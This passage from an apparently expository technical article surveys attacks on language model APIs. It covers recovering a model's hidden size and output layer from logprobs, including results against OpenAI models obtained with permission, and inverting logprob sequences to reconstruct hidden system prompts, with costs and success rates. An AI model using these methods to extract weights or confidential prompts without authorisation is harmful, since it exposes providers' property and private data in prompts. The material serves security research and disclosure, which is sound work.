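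Real transformers also rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before each layer reads it, and only rotations and reflections are compatible with that step. An attacker can therefore in principle narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, although Carlini and colleagues considered their method for this too slow for large models. They also suggest that low-precision storage might remove the remaining ambiguity. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so every entry of W has one of a small set of values, and almost any wrong G would produce entries outside that set. Finding the right G is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), though particular cases could be easier.

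### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six models with public weights. To measure the error in an extracted layer, they used least squares to find the d by d matrix that, when multiplied with the layer, brings it closest to the true W, then took the root mean square of the remaining differences. An attacker couldn't do this, since it requires the true W.

| Model | True d | Recovered d | Error in W |
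|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, was the only one whose recovered size was off by more than one. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues give an error of 2 × 10⁻² between a randomly initialised model and the real weights. The errors for the Pythia and LLaMA models are at least 250 times smaller, and the error for GPT-2 XL is about 33 times smaller.

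The size is much easier to recover than the layer when measurements are noisy. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of a toy model with d = 64. Even when the noise was about as large as the logits, the method still returned 64, although the ratio that marks the drop fell from about 25,000 at the lowest noise level to 2.6. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise.

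### The production models

Carlini and colleagues then attacked five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they had advance permission. They obtained the logits with the cheapest method in the previous section, which reads several positions per call. They could publish the sizes of the three older models because OpenAI had since retired them.

| Model | Recovered d | Cost of finding d | Cost of the full layer | Error in W |
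|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | – |

OpenAI confirmed that all three sizes were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the sizes of the other two models, both versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but did not publish them. Until then, outsiders had estimated the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models of known size.

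The paper is inconsistent about how many output layers were extracted. The text says both attacks worked on all five models, but the results table marks the layers of babbage-002 and the gpt-3.5-turbo models as not extracted, to keep the weights secure, and gives only estimated costs for them. The abstract claims the full layer only for ada and babbage, which is the safer reading. The errors for these two are about ten times those for the Pythia and LLaMA models. The extracted weights are still close to the true ones, with errors roughly 30 to 40 times smaller than the random baseline, if the same baseline applies.

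The outputs of ada and babbage also revealed which type of normalisation they use before the output layer. Transformers commonly use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries before rescaling it, which removes one dimension, while RMSNorm only rescales. LayerNorm usually adds a fixed vector afterwards, which hides the missing dimension. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels that fixed vector, so the measured size of the hidden vector drops by one if the model uses LayerNorm and stays the same if it uses RMSNorm. For ada and babbage it dropped by one. This fits what was known of GPT-3, the family both belong to, which took almost all of its architecture from GPT-2. To check for false positives, Carlini and colleagues ran the test on Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with added fixed vectors, and found no drop.

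### When the attacker knows the hidden states

An attacker who can compute the hidden states can recover W without the unknown matrix G. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues had already studied this case in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021). They attacked text classifiers that combine a public encoder, such as Google's BERT, with a private output layer that has one row per class. The attacker runs the public encoder on some texts to get H, sends the same texts to the API to get Q, and solves Q = WH for W by least squares. The only remaining ambiguity is that adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change the softmax output.

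The method works without low-rank structure, which these classifiers lack. They distinguish two or three classes and have hidden sizes of 512 or 768, so their outputs have far fewer dimensions than their hidden states. Counting the output dimensions would therefore give no information about the hidden size d.

The attack works best when the classifier's owner has left the encoder unchanged, but those classifiers are less accurate. With an unchanged BERT encoder, 769 queries produced a copy of a sentiment classifier that agreed with the original on every input. That classifier was only 75% accurate, and a three-class classifier built the same way was 43% accurate. When the owner also trained the encoder, accuracy rose to 91% and 83%, but the copies' agreement with the originals fell to 83% and 44%, and 44% is not much better than guessing among three classes.

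Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues partly make up for this with a hybrid attack. They first train their own copy of the encoder on the target's answers, then use the copy's hidden states to solve for the output layer. Using 6,734 to 39,270 queries, depending on the task, the hybrid attack produced a more accurate copy than training alone in 17 of 18 comparisons, with gains of at most three percentage points.

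### What the stolen layer is good for

The most useful thing the attack recovers is probably d, the model's width, which tends to increase with the total number of parameters. In LLaMA 65B, W has 262 million entries, only about 0.4% of the parameters, and it can't produce text without the network that computes h. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but they suggest that knowing it might strengthen other attacks and that changes in it could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works.

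The extracted layer, like the stored outputs in M, can be used to compute a full distribution from d + 1 logprobs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a way to recover hidden prompts that uses the same linear relation to compress each output into d numbers.

The unknown matrix G rules out some other uses of the extracted layers. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a way to inspect a model using only W and the tokenizer. It takes the singular value decomposition of W and lists the highest-scoring tokens along each leading direction. A rotation of W leaves those directions in token space unchanged, but a general G changes them. The lists for ada and babbage would therefore depend partly on G, unless G were first narrowed down to a rotation.

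### Going beyond the last layer

Even an attacker who knows G can't recover all of W from the output probabilities, because adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change them. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can reveal the missing part. For example, logits of (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities. The attacker adds a bias of 2 to the first token and a bias of 4 plus about 0.0000014 to the second. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by that small amount in both cases. But the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two, including 32. With the first pair of logits, both sums round to 32, because the extra amount is less than half the gap there, so the tokens tie. With the second pair, the sums are just below 32, where the gap is half as wide, so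 the extra amount rounds up and the second token wins. If the server breaks ties in favour of the first token, its choice reveals which pair it has.

At most 52 such queries recover two logits exactly, including the constant that softmax hides, if the attacker knows their approximate range. Chen and Gong used the method to extract the whole output layer of a small model (V = 512, d = 64) from its token choices alone, though the d by d matrix remains unknown. The attack also requires a server that adds biases to the logits in 32-bit arithmetic, computes the same logits every time and always picks the top token.

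Extracting the earlier layers is much harder. Researchers had already extracted whole networks, but only small ones, largely by making very small changes to the input and observing the output. An API user can't do this with a language model, because it takes whole tokens as input. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past one layer, because the rest of the network isn't linear.

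Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, avoid the input problem by assuming direct access to a feed-forward block inside the model. This block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a smooth function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Each output's second derivatives are weighted sums of the same terms, one for each row of the first matrix, and only the weights differ between outputs. Hasan and Vassilev estimate these derivatives from 8,193 closely spaced inputs and solve for the shared terms, which gives the directions of the rows. On small image classifiers, the recovered directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 (1 is a perfect match). When they used these directions to build a replacement block, the classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.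 But an ordinary API doesn't let users feed vectors into a block and read its outputs. The method also needs 2d² + 1 inputs for a block whose input vectors have d entries, which is about 34 million when d = 4,096.

Khilar argues that no technique could recover most of the parameters before the output layer from outputs alone, because the outputs don't determine them. In a toy model with d = 64, the inputs to the last feed-forward block vary along only 8 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 entries in the block's first matrix can change without affecting any output. Adding two hidden units that cancel each other also leaves every output the same, so the block's width can't be determined from the outputs either.

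The figure of 1,792 follows from the choice of 8 dimensions, and the inputs to a block in a real language model probably vary along many more. The argument also matters less to an attacker than it first seems, because a working copy doesn't need parameters that never affect an output. The harder problem is that the attacker knows the hidden state that leaves the last block, up to a linear map, but not the one that enters it.

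Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require its parameters. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for doing this when the attacker can ask for continuations of chosen beginnings. In that paper, "low-rank" refers instead to a table with the probability of every possible continuation after every possible beginning. A model with a small d can still have a table of very high rank.

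## The hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and the limits of counting dimensions

The three sizes that Carlini and colleagues published are those of retired models. Around the start of 2024, their group and Finlayson's also measured gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI was still selling. Carlini's group withheld its numbers, which are correct, while Finlayson's published an estimate that may be wrong.

### Two measurements

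Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo version 0125 between 1 and 19 February 2024. They had tested their procedure on open Pythia models with d between 512 and 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at d every time. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the drop came between the 4,600th and the 4,650th value.

Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the model's hidden size, d, is 4,096. Developers have traditionally set d to a power of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the drop in singular values. The researchers also expected errors to raise the count. If a bug in their code or OpenAI's had corrupted 504 of the outputs, a model with d = 4,096 would appear to have d = 4,600.

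| | Finlayson and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of gpt-3.5-turbo | 0125 | instruct and 1106 |
| Measured result | Drop between 4,600 and 4,650 | Exact sizes, unpublished |
| Published estimate of d | 4,096 | None |
| Did OpenAI confirm it? | No | Yes |
| Cost of finding d | Under $1,000 | $200 and $800 |

OpenAI confirmed the sizes that Carlini and colleagues found and asked them not to publish the figures. They agreed, and deleted the data. (They did so before they had devised the test that tells LayerNorm from RMSNorm, so they never ran it on these models.)

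The confirmation is good evidence that counting dimensions works on a commercial model of this kind. It doesn't support the figure of 4,096 in particular, because it concerns other versions, and Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the two groups' figures agree. Finlayson and colleagues point out that OpenAI was still developing gpt-3.5-turbo and that its running costs were falling, so its size may have changed.

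The argument for 4,096 is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's babbage-002 has d = 1,536, which is 3 × 512, and its GPT-2 XL has d = 1,600. Neither is a power of two. A d of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fall inside the observed range and require few or no bad outputs. A d of 4,096 would require between 504 and 554 bad outputs, or 8% to 9% of everything collected, and Finlayson and colleagues don't identify any.

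Repeating the count on a random 5,000 of the 6,000 existing outputs could have helped decide between the two. If bad outputs were spread evenly, the sample would contain about 420 of them, and the count would fall from 4,600 to about 4,516. If d were really 4,608, the count would stay at 4,600. Finlayson and colleagues don't report a check like this. The public evidence suggests that version 0125 had a hidden size of at most about 4,650, but it doesn't settle the exact number.

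### Why the width doesn't give the parameter count

Finlayson and colleagues then estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has around 7 billion active parameters, since most known transformers with d = 4,096 are about that size. A standard transformer layer has roughly 12d² parameters, 4d² in the attention block and 8d² in the feed-forward block. For d = 4,096 that is about 200 million per layer, or 6.4 billion for 32 layers.

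But the outputs don't reveal the number of layers. With 64 layers, the same width would give 12.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B have nearly the same number of parameters, about 1.5 and 1.4 billion, but GPT-2 XL has a hidden size of 1,600 and 48 layers, while Pythia-1.4B has a hidden size of 2,048 and 24 layers. Finlayson and colleagues argue that unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse, which makes extreme combinations unlikely but still leaves a wide range of possible parameter counts.

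The other problem is mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and send each token through only one or a few of them. Suppose a model with d = 4,096 and 32 layers has eight such blocks per layer and uses one per token. It has about 68d² parameters per layer, or 36 billion in total, but only 6.4 billion are active for any one token. Its outputs have the same number of dimensions as those of the ordinary 6.4-billion-parameter model. This is why Finlayson and colleagues limit their estimate to active parameters.

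### Dimensions too faint to count

The count can also be too low. Rounding errors produce small singular values that form a floor. A dimension that the model uses only slightly can have a singular value below this floor, or so close to it that the largest drop in singular values comes earlier.

How high the floor is depends on the size of the table as well as on the errors. If the errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, random matrix theory puts the floor for n prompts and V tokens at about

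$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{n}\right)$$

while a dimension that typically changes each log-ratio by s has a singular value of about s√(Vn). With V = 100,000 and n = 6,000, the floor is 394σ and the dimension's singular value is about 24,500s. The dimension therefore rises above the floor even if its effect on each log-ratio is some 60 times smaller than the error. This helps explain why Khilar's toy model still gave the right size when the noise was about as large as the logits.

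Measurement can miss dimensions that a model barely uses. GPT-2 Small has d = 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757. To find out why, they ran 10,000 prompts through the model and applied the singular value decomposition to the hidden states. At the default precision, the hidden states varied in only 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic, they varied in all 768, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. So 757 is a fair description of how the model behaves in practice.

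This also weakens the claim that errors can only raise the count, and with it the upper limit of 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The limit holds only if the model uses all its dimensions strongly enough to be detected. Of the six open models, only GPT-2 Small did not, so a large shortfall in gpt-3.5-turbo seems unlikely.

LayerNorm can also reduce the count by one, because it makes the hidden vector's entries sum to zero. In a toy model with d = 2, every hidden state becomes (t, −t) for some t, so the states lie on a line through the origin. If the model then adds a fixed vector such as (1, 2), the states become (1 + t, 2 − t). This line doesn't pass through the origin, so any two different states on it span both dimensions. Every model with LayerNorm that Carlini and colleagues surveyed adds such a vector, so the count is normally d. Without the added vector, it would be d − 1.

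In the other direction, a fixed vector added to the logits adds one dimension, as does the softmax constant if the attacker forgets to cancel it. Together these effects can shift the count by one or two, far less than the gap of 500 between Finlayson and colleagues' measurement and their guess.

### How bad outputs raise the count

A wrongly recorded output almost certainly lies outside the output subspace. In the toy model from the first section, the third log-ratio always equals the sum of the first two, so an attacker who records (1, 2, 5) by mistake gets a table with three dimensions instead of two. A real table with V = 100,000 has so many directions outside the subspace that two unrelated errors almost never point the same way. Each bad output therefore adds one dimension to the count, as in the example with 504. If one bug had caused the same error in all 504, they would have added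 only one dimension.

Noise in every output raises the floor without adding to the count, but a few noisy outputs among many clean ones inflate the count. Suppose the clean outputs have errors of about one millionth, which puts the floor near 0.0004. An output with an error of 0.01 in each of its 100,000 entries is displaced from the subspace by 0.01 × √100,000, or about 3.2, which is 8,000 times the floor. There would then be d large singular values, one of around 3 for every bad output, and a steep fall to the floor. The largest ratio between consecutive singular values would come after the bad outputs, so the count would include them. If the errors varied a lot in size, the fall would be gradual, which may be why the drop for gpt-3.5-turbo was spread over a range of 50.

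### Answers that change from call to call

Some bad outputs likely arose because OpenAI's API didn't always return the same logprobs for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues noticed this and modelled the API as choosing at random among n slightly different versions of each output.

This would do no harm if a single call returned the whole output, because W maps the slightly different hidden state into the same subspace. But an attacker assembles each output from thousands of calls. In the toy model, suppose half the calls come from a run with h = (1, 2) and half from a run with h = (1.01, 2). The log-ratios are (1, 2, 3) in the first run and (1.01, 2, 3.01) in the second, and both satisfy the rule. If the attacker reads tokens 1 and 2 from the first run and token 3 from the second, they get (1, 2, 3.01), which breaks the rule.

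The attacker therefore has to sort the answers by version. Finlayson and colleagues did this by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased in every call. Biases on other tokens change the softmax total, which lowers both logprobs by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same and can be used to label the version. If some calls return a gap of 0.6931 and others 0.6934, the attacker groups them separately and continues until one group covers the whole vocabulary.

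The label uses up a slot, so each call to a top-5 API gives three new values instead of four. With four equally common versions, it also takes four calls on average to get a particular batch of tokens from a particular version. Together, these account for the 133,000 calls per output in the earlier cost table. The number of calls rises in proportion to the number of versions, and the method fails if the variation is continuous, because hardly any two calls then share a label.

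### Why servers give varying results

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might be running copies of the model on different hardware. Later work found a cause that is present even on a single machine.

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice gives 1,230, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model performs sums with thousands of terms, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits them among many cores. The usual explanation for the variation was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

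In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that this is mostly wrong. The GPU routines that compute a model's outputs almost always add in a fixed order, so the same batch of requests gives the same result every time. But a server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same account. Users can't see or control the other requests, so the rounding looks random to them.

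Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, with the temperature at zero. It got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least on fixed hardware. In a test on a smaller model, the replacement increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

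LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In 50 trials of the same request, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time.

A commercial API's outputs can also vary with the type of GPU, the version of its software and the routines the provider uses (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). In mixture-of-experts models, the blocks that process a token can also depend on the other requests in the batch, because each block has limited capacity. This changes the calculation itself, not just the rounding. The subspace is unaffected, but the attacker may have more versions to sort.

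### How large the differences are

Differences in the text are a poor guide to differences in the logprobs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds, where divergences were rare and mostly occurred at a few token positions. At most positions one token is much more likely than the others, so a slight change in the logits doesn't change which token the model picks.

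In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt. They ran each prompt 50 times in batches with randomly chosen other prompts and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the difference reached 5 points. The variation grew with batch size. The results were similar across four kinds of GPU and models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

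The 90% figure makes the outputs look more stable than they are for this purpose. Most of the top ten tokens have probabilities close to zero, and a tiny probability can't change by much in absolute terms. Fu and colleagues found about the same variation in the logits at every level of probability. A small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ and its logprob by about (1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.2, a token at 50% moves by about 5 percentage points and a token at 0.1% by only about 0.02, but the unlikely token's logprob changes by about 0.2, twice as much as the likely one's.

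A shift of 0.2 is extreme, but even a shift of 0.001 would be thousands of times larger than the rounding errors in the reference-token method. Unsorted variation between calls therefore threatens accuracy much more than the limited precision of the returned numbers does. Fu and colleagues ran every model on a single GPU, and they expect more variation when a model is spread over several, as large commercial models usually are.

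Commercial APIs can still return different logprobs for the same prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's logprob fluctuated around an average.

When outputs vary among more than a few versions, an attacker can average them. Log-ratios are linear in the hidden state, so the average of many log-ratios is W (with the reference row subtracted) times the average hidden state, which is also a point in the subspace. An attacker who measures each token many times, always with the reference token in the same call, therefore gets a consistent output. However, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of calls, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 10,000 times as many. Averaging is therefore useful for monitoring a handful of tokens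 but impractical for reconstructing W. An attacker who wants only d can tolerate much more noise, provided that it is spread evenly over the outputs.

### Which architectures defeat the count

These errors all concern models whose logits are a fixed matrix times a d-dimensional vector. The table shows what a perfect measurement would give for other designs, given enough prompts and tokens.

| Feature of the model | Dimensions counted |
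|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | d |
| Any temperature above zero | d |
| A hidden prompt before the user's text | d |
| Vocabulary no larger than d | V − 1 |
| Extra layer of width t and a nonlinear function before the logits | Up to t |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Can be far above d |
| Nonlinear function applied to the logits | Can be far above d |

Mixture-of-experts layers and hidden prompts change how the network computes h, but not how it turns h into outputs. Temperature divides every logit by the same number. At a temperature of 2, the toy model's log-ratios of (1, 2, 3) become (0.5, 1, 1.5), and the third is still the sum of the first two.

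Counting dimensions can reveal d only if the vocabulary is larger than d. Finlayson and colleagues mention models that work with bytes instead of tokens. A byte has 256 possible values, which give 255 log-ratios, so the count is 255 whether d is 500 or 5,000. An attacker who measures too few tokens of an ordinary model has the same problem. If they look at 1,000 tokens of a model with d = 4,096, they will find 999 log-ratios that appear independent. They can infer d only when the count stops rising as they add both tokens and prompts.

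As the first section described, a mixture of softmaxes with d = 280 had a measured rank of 9,981. Applying a nonlinear function directly to the logits can also raise the measured rank above d. Suppose the toy model replaced each logit ℓ with 30 tanh(ℓ/30), which smoothly limits logits to between −30 and 30. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0 would become 0.9996, 1.9970, 2.9900 and 0, so the third would be 0.0066 less than the sum of the first two. That difference is tens of thousands of times larger than a 32-bit rounding error, and it varies from prompt to prompt in a way that no single plane can fit.

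How well such a function hides d depends on how strongly it distorts the logits. If the logits are small compared with the limit of 30, the outputs stay close to the original subspace, and a smaller drop in the singular values may remain at d. An attacker who knew the formula could also try to invert it. They would have to guess the constant that softmax removes from each output, and could check their guesses by whether the rank fell.

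Carlini and colleagues describe a more thorough change, in which the model first maps h to a wider vector of t numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and then computes the logits. If t is larger than V, the outputs can fill the whole space. But the last matrix then has more than V² entries. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is over 10 billion, more than all the parameters in LLaMA 7B. A smaller t would need fewer parameters, but an attacker would then measure t instead of d.

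## Recovering hidden prompts from compressed probability sequences

The log-ratios that reveal a model's size also contain information about the text the model is processing, including text the user can't see. Many companies put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before whatever the user types. Prompt inversion reconstructs such text from the model's outputs. It could let someone steal a prompt or read private information in it, but it could also let outsiders check what instructions a company gives its product.

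*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduces PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which relies on the softmax bottleneck to recover hidden prompts from compressed probability sequences. PILS improves on L2T (logit-to-text), the inverter that Morris and colleagues built in 2023.

### Reading one full vector

An inverter is a neural network that guesses the prompt from a model's outputs. Morris and colleagues started from T5-base, a Google model with 222 million parameters. Its encoder reads a sequence of vectors, normally one for each token of a text, and its decoder writes a new text. They split the V = 32,000 next-token logprobs of their target, Llama 2 7B, into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, the size of T5's vectors. Each piece went through a small network and then into the encoder, as if the distribution were a text of 42 tokens.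 They trained the inverter on about 2.3 million prompts.

L2T recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2, which only continues text, and 23.4% from Llama 2 Chat, which is trained to answer users. Many of the misses were close. For example, L2T reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as the same kind of question about *The Catcher in the Rye*. In a test with personal details, the inverter for the chat model got 84% of country names right but fewer than 2% of surnames.

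Morris and colleagues also found that L2T needs nearly the whole distribution to recover prompts well. They scored it with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences the recovered prompt and the original share. In a smaller version of the experiment, BLEU was 38.5 with the full distribution, 30.7 with the 10,000 most likely tokens, and 21.4 with the top 1,000, even though those 1,000 hold 98% of the probability on average.

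They concluded that the tail of the distribution contains significant information. But the top 10,000 logprobs determine all the others, up to rounding, because 10,000 is more than twice the target's hidden size. Those logprobs probably still contained the information, but in a form the inverter couldn't use, because the top 10,000 tokens are a different set for every prompt and the inverter would have to solve a different system of equations each time.

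L2T also uses only the first generation step. The hidden state at that step predicts the first token of the answer, which is often something like "Sure", so it may leave out details of the prompt that matter only for later tokens. Using more steps would help, but each step adds another V logprobs. For 2 million prompts and 16 steps, the training data would take about 4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. The encoder would also have to read 672 vectors per prompt instead of 42, and the computation in its attention layers grows with the square of that number.

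### Compressing each step

PILS replaces each full distribution with about d log-ratios. The attacker picks a fixed set of tokens and a reference token, has the model generate T tokens greedily, and computes the log-ratios at every step. As in the first section, r = Ah, with the same matrix A at every step and for every prompt. The attacker doesn't need to know A, because the inverter is trained on log-ratios produced with that same A. An inverter would therefore stop working if the provider changed W enough.

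An adapter, a small network with one hidden layer, then turns each of the T short vectors into 768 numbers. T5's encoder processes the results as a sequence of T tokens, and the decoder generates the prompt. The compressed training data for 16 steps takes up just over 500 gigabytes, about an eighth of the space the full distributions would need. Training took 100 passes over 2 million prompts, which lasted a week on four GPUs.

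In theory, any d tokens with linearly independent rows are enough. In practice, the inverter worked better with d + 100 random tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first d have almost dependent rows. The toy model from the first section shows why this is a problem. Suppose the row for token 3 were (1, 0.001) instead of (1, 1). With h = (1, 2), the log-ratios of tokens 1 and 3 would be 1 and 1.002. The second entry of h could be recovered from the difference of 0.002, but the inverter computes mostly in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so both log-ratios round to 1 and the second entry is lost.

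Choosing the tokens at random avoids any cluster of similar tokens, and the extra 100 strengthen the remaining weak directions. For a d by d matrix with random rows, random matrix theory puts the singular value of the weakest direction at roughly 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. With 100 more rows it would be about √4,196 − √4,096 = 0.78, some 50 times larger. The real rows of W aren't random, so the gain will differ, but 100 extra tokens is a small precaution when d is in the thousands.

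The paper describes its compression as lossless, which is true of the log-ratios up to rounding but not of the adapter, which has to fit 4,096 numbers into 768. The paper uses a nonlinear adapter because a linear one would lose information, but any continuous function from 4,096 dimensions to 768 must also send some different inputs to the same output. The adapter can at best learn which differences matter for guessing prompts. The paper suggests that a larger adapter might improve the results.

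### What an inversion costs

The compression is easiest to see for gpt-3.5-turbo, which has a vocabulary size of V = 100,277. The paper uses a hidden size of 4,600, the point where the singular values dropped in Finlayson and colleagues' measurement, rather than their final estimate of 4,096.

| | L2T, one step | PILS, one step | PILS, 21 steps | PILS, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs needed | 100,277 | 4,600 | 96,600 | 294,400 |
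| Calls at four logprobs each | 25,070 | 1,150 | 24,150 | 73,600 |

PILS can read 21 steps for less than the cost of one full vector, even with the 100 extra tokens. Its best results use 64 steps, which cost about three times as much as L2T. At the price per call in the earlier cost table, PILS then costs about 37 cents per hidden prompt, and more if the prompt is long.

These figures assume that the attacker can measure any generation step. A logit bias applies to the whole response, so a bias meant for the fifth token would also change the first four. The attacker therefore needs an API that accepts the first four tokens as given and continues from there.

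They also leave out the cost of training, which is much larger. Collecting 4,600 logprobs for 16 steps of 2 million prompts would take about 37 billion calls and cost about $180,000 at the same price. The PILS experiments avoided this cost by using open models, which the researchers could run themselves. An attacker on a closed model would have to pay this cost, train on fewer prompts, or train on an open model and hope that the inverter transfers to the closed one.

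Training on fewer prompts may not be enough. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained L2T on only 15,000 prompts per dataset and got an average exact recovery rate of 0.05% on Llama 2 Chat. They didn't test PILS, which takes a more compact input and might need less data.

### Results on Llama 2 Chat

The main rival to both methods, output-to-prompt (O2P), uses only the model's text output. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes how O2P samples 64 answers to the same hidden prompt and feeds them all to a T5 inverter. The differences between the answers help identify the prompt. Training used 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one GPU.

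The table gives the PILS paper's figures for the share of prompts each method recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat. The first column covers held-out prompts of the kind the inverters trained on. The other two cover kinds they didn't train on: requests for code and questions from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Instructions | Code | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
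| L2T | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| L2T, optimised for this model | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| O2P | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, trained and tested on 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, trained and tested on 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 16, tested on 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS, trained and tested on 32 steps | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| PILS, trained on 32, tested on 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

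With one step, PILS and L2T have the same information, so comparing them tests whether the compression loses anything. PILS scores 24.3% and L2T scores 17.0%, but I wouldn't read much into the seven-point gap because L2T's score varies depending on who measures it.

Morris and colleagues report 23.4% for L2T on Llama 2 Chat, while Zhang and colleagues got 26.6% when they ran it on the same model. On the base model, the PILS paper reports nearly equal results for the two methods, 27.0% and 26.6%. These results suggest that 4,196 log-ratios work about as well as 32,000 logprobs.

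The large gains come from using more generation steps. The paper traces one prompt and finds that most of it becomes recoverable within a few steps, while words such as "felt" and "afraid" do so only later. Sometimes a word becomes recoverable when the model writes a related one, as "afraid" did when the model wrote "fear". Chat models tend to paraphrase the prompt at the start of an answer, and base models tend to repeat it verbatim.

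Inverters also improved when given more steps than they were trained on. When given 32 steps, an inverter trained on 16 went from 40.5% to 45.4% on ordinary instructions and from 23.4% to 56.7% on code. The paper's abstract reports gains of 5 to 27 points, but the gain on code is 33. One-step inverters did not improve, and the gains for the others level off as steps are added. A likely reason for the gains is that T5 encodes relative rather than absolute positions and had already learned to process long texts in pretraining.

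The jump on code probably depends on where the model's paraphrase of the prompt ends. One hidden prompt in the paper asks for a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array. Llama 2 Chat's answer opens with "Sure!" and then restates the request almost word for word. This takes about 18 tokens, so an inverter that stops at 16 misses the end of the restatement.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the logprobs and how much from the text, since the hidden states at later steps also encode what the model has just written. Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on single text outputs from Llama 2 Chat, and it recovered no prompts exactly. That suggests the logprobs matter a lot, but their inverter differed from PILS in other ways. A cleaner test would give the same T5 the same 32 generated tokens with and without the log-ratios, but the PILS paper doesn't include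 one.

Recovering prompts from base models may not require any of these techniques. Asking Llama 2 to print its prompt, using the best of about 20 phrasings, recovered 61.5% of the code prompts and 64.5% of the Anthropic ones, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for PILS. The same requests recovered no prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

### Where PILS does worse

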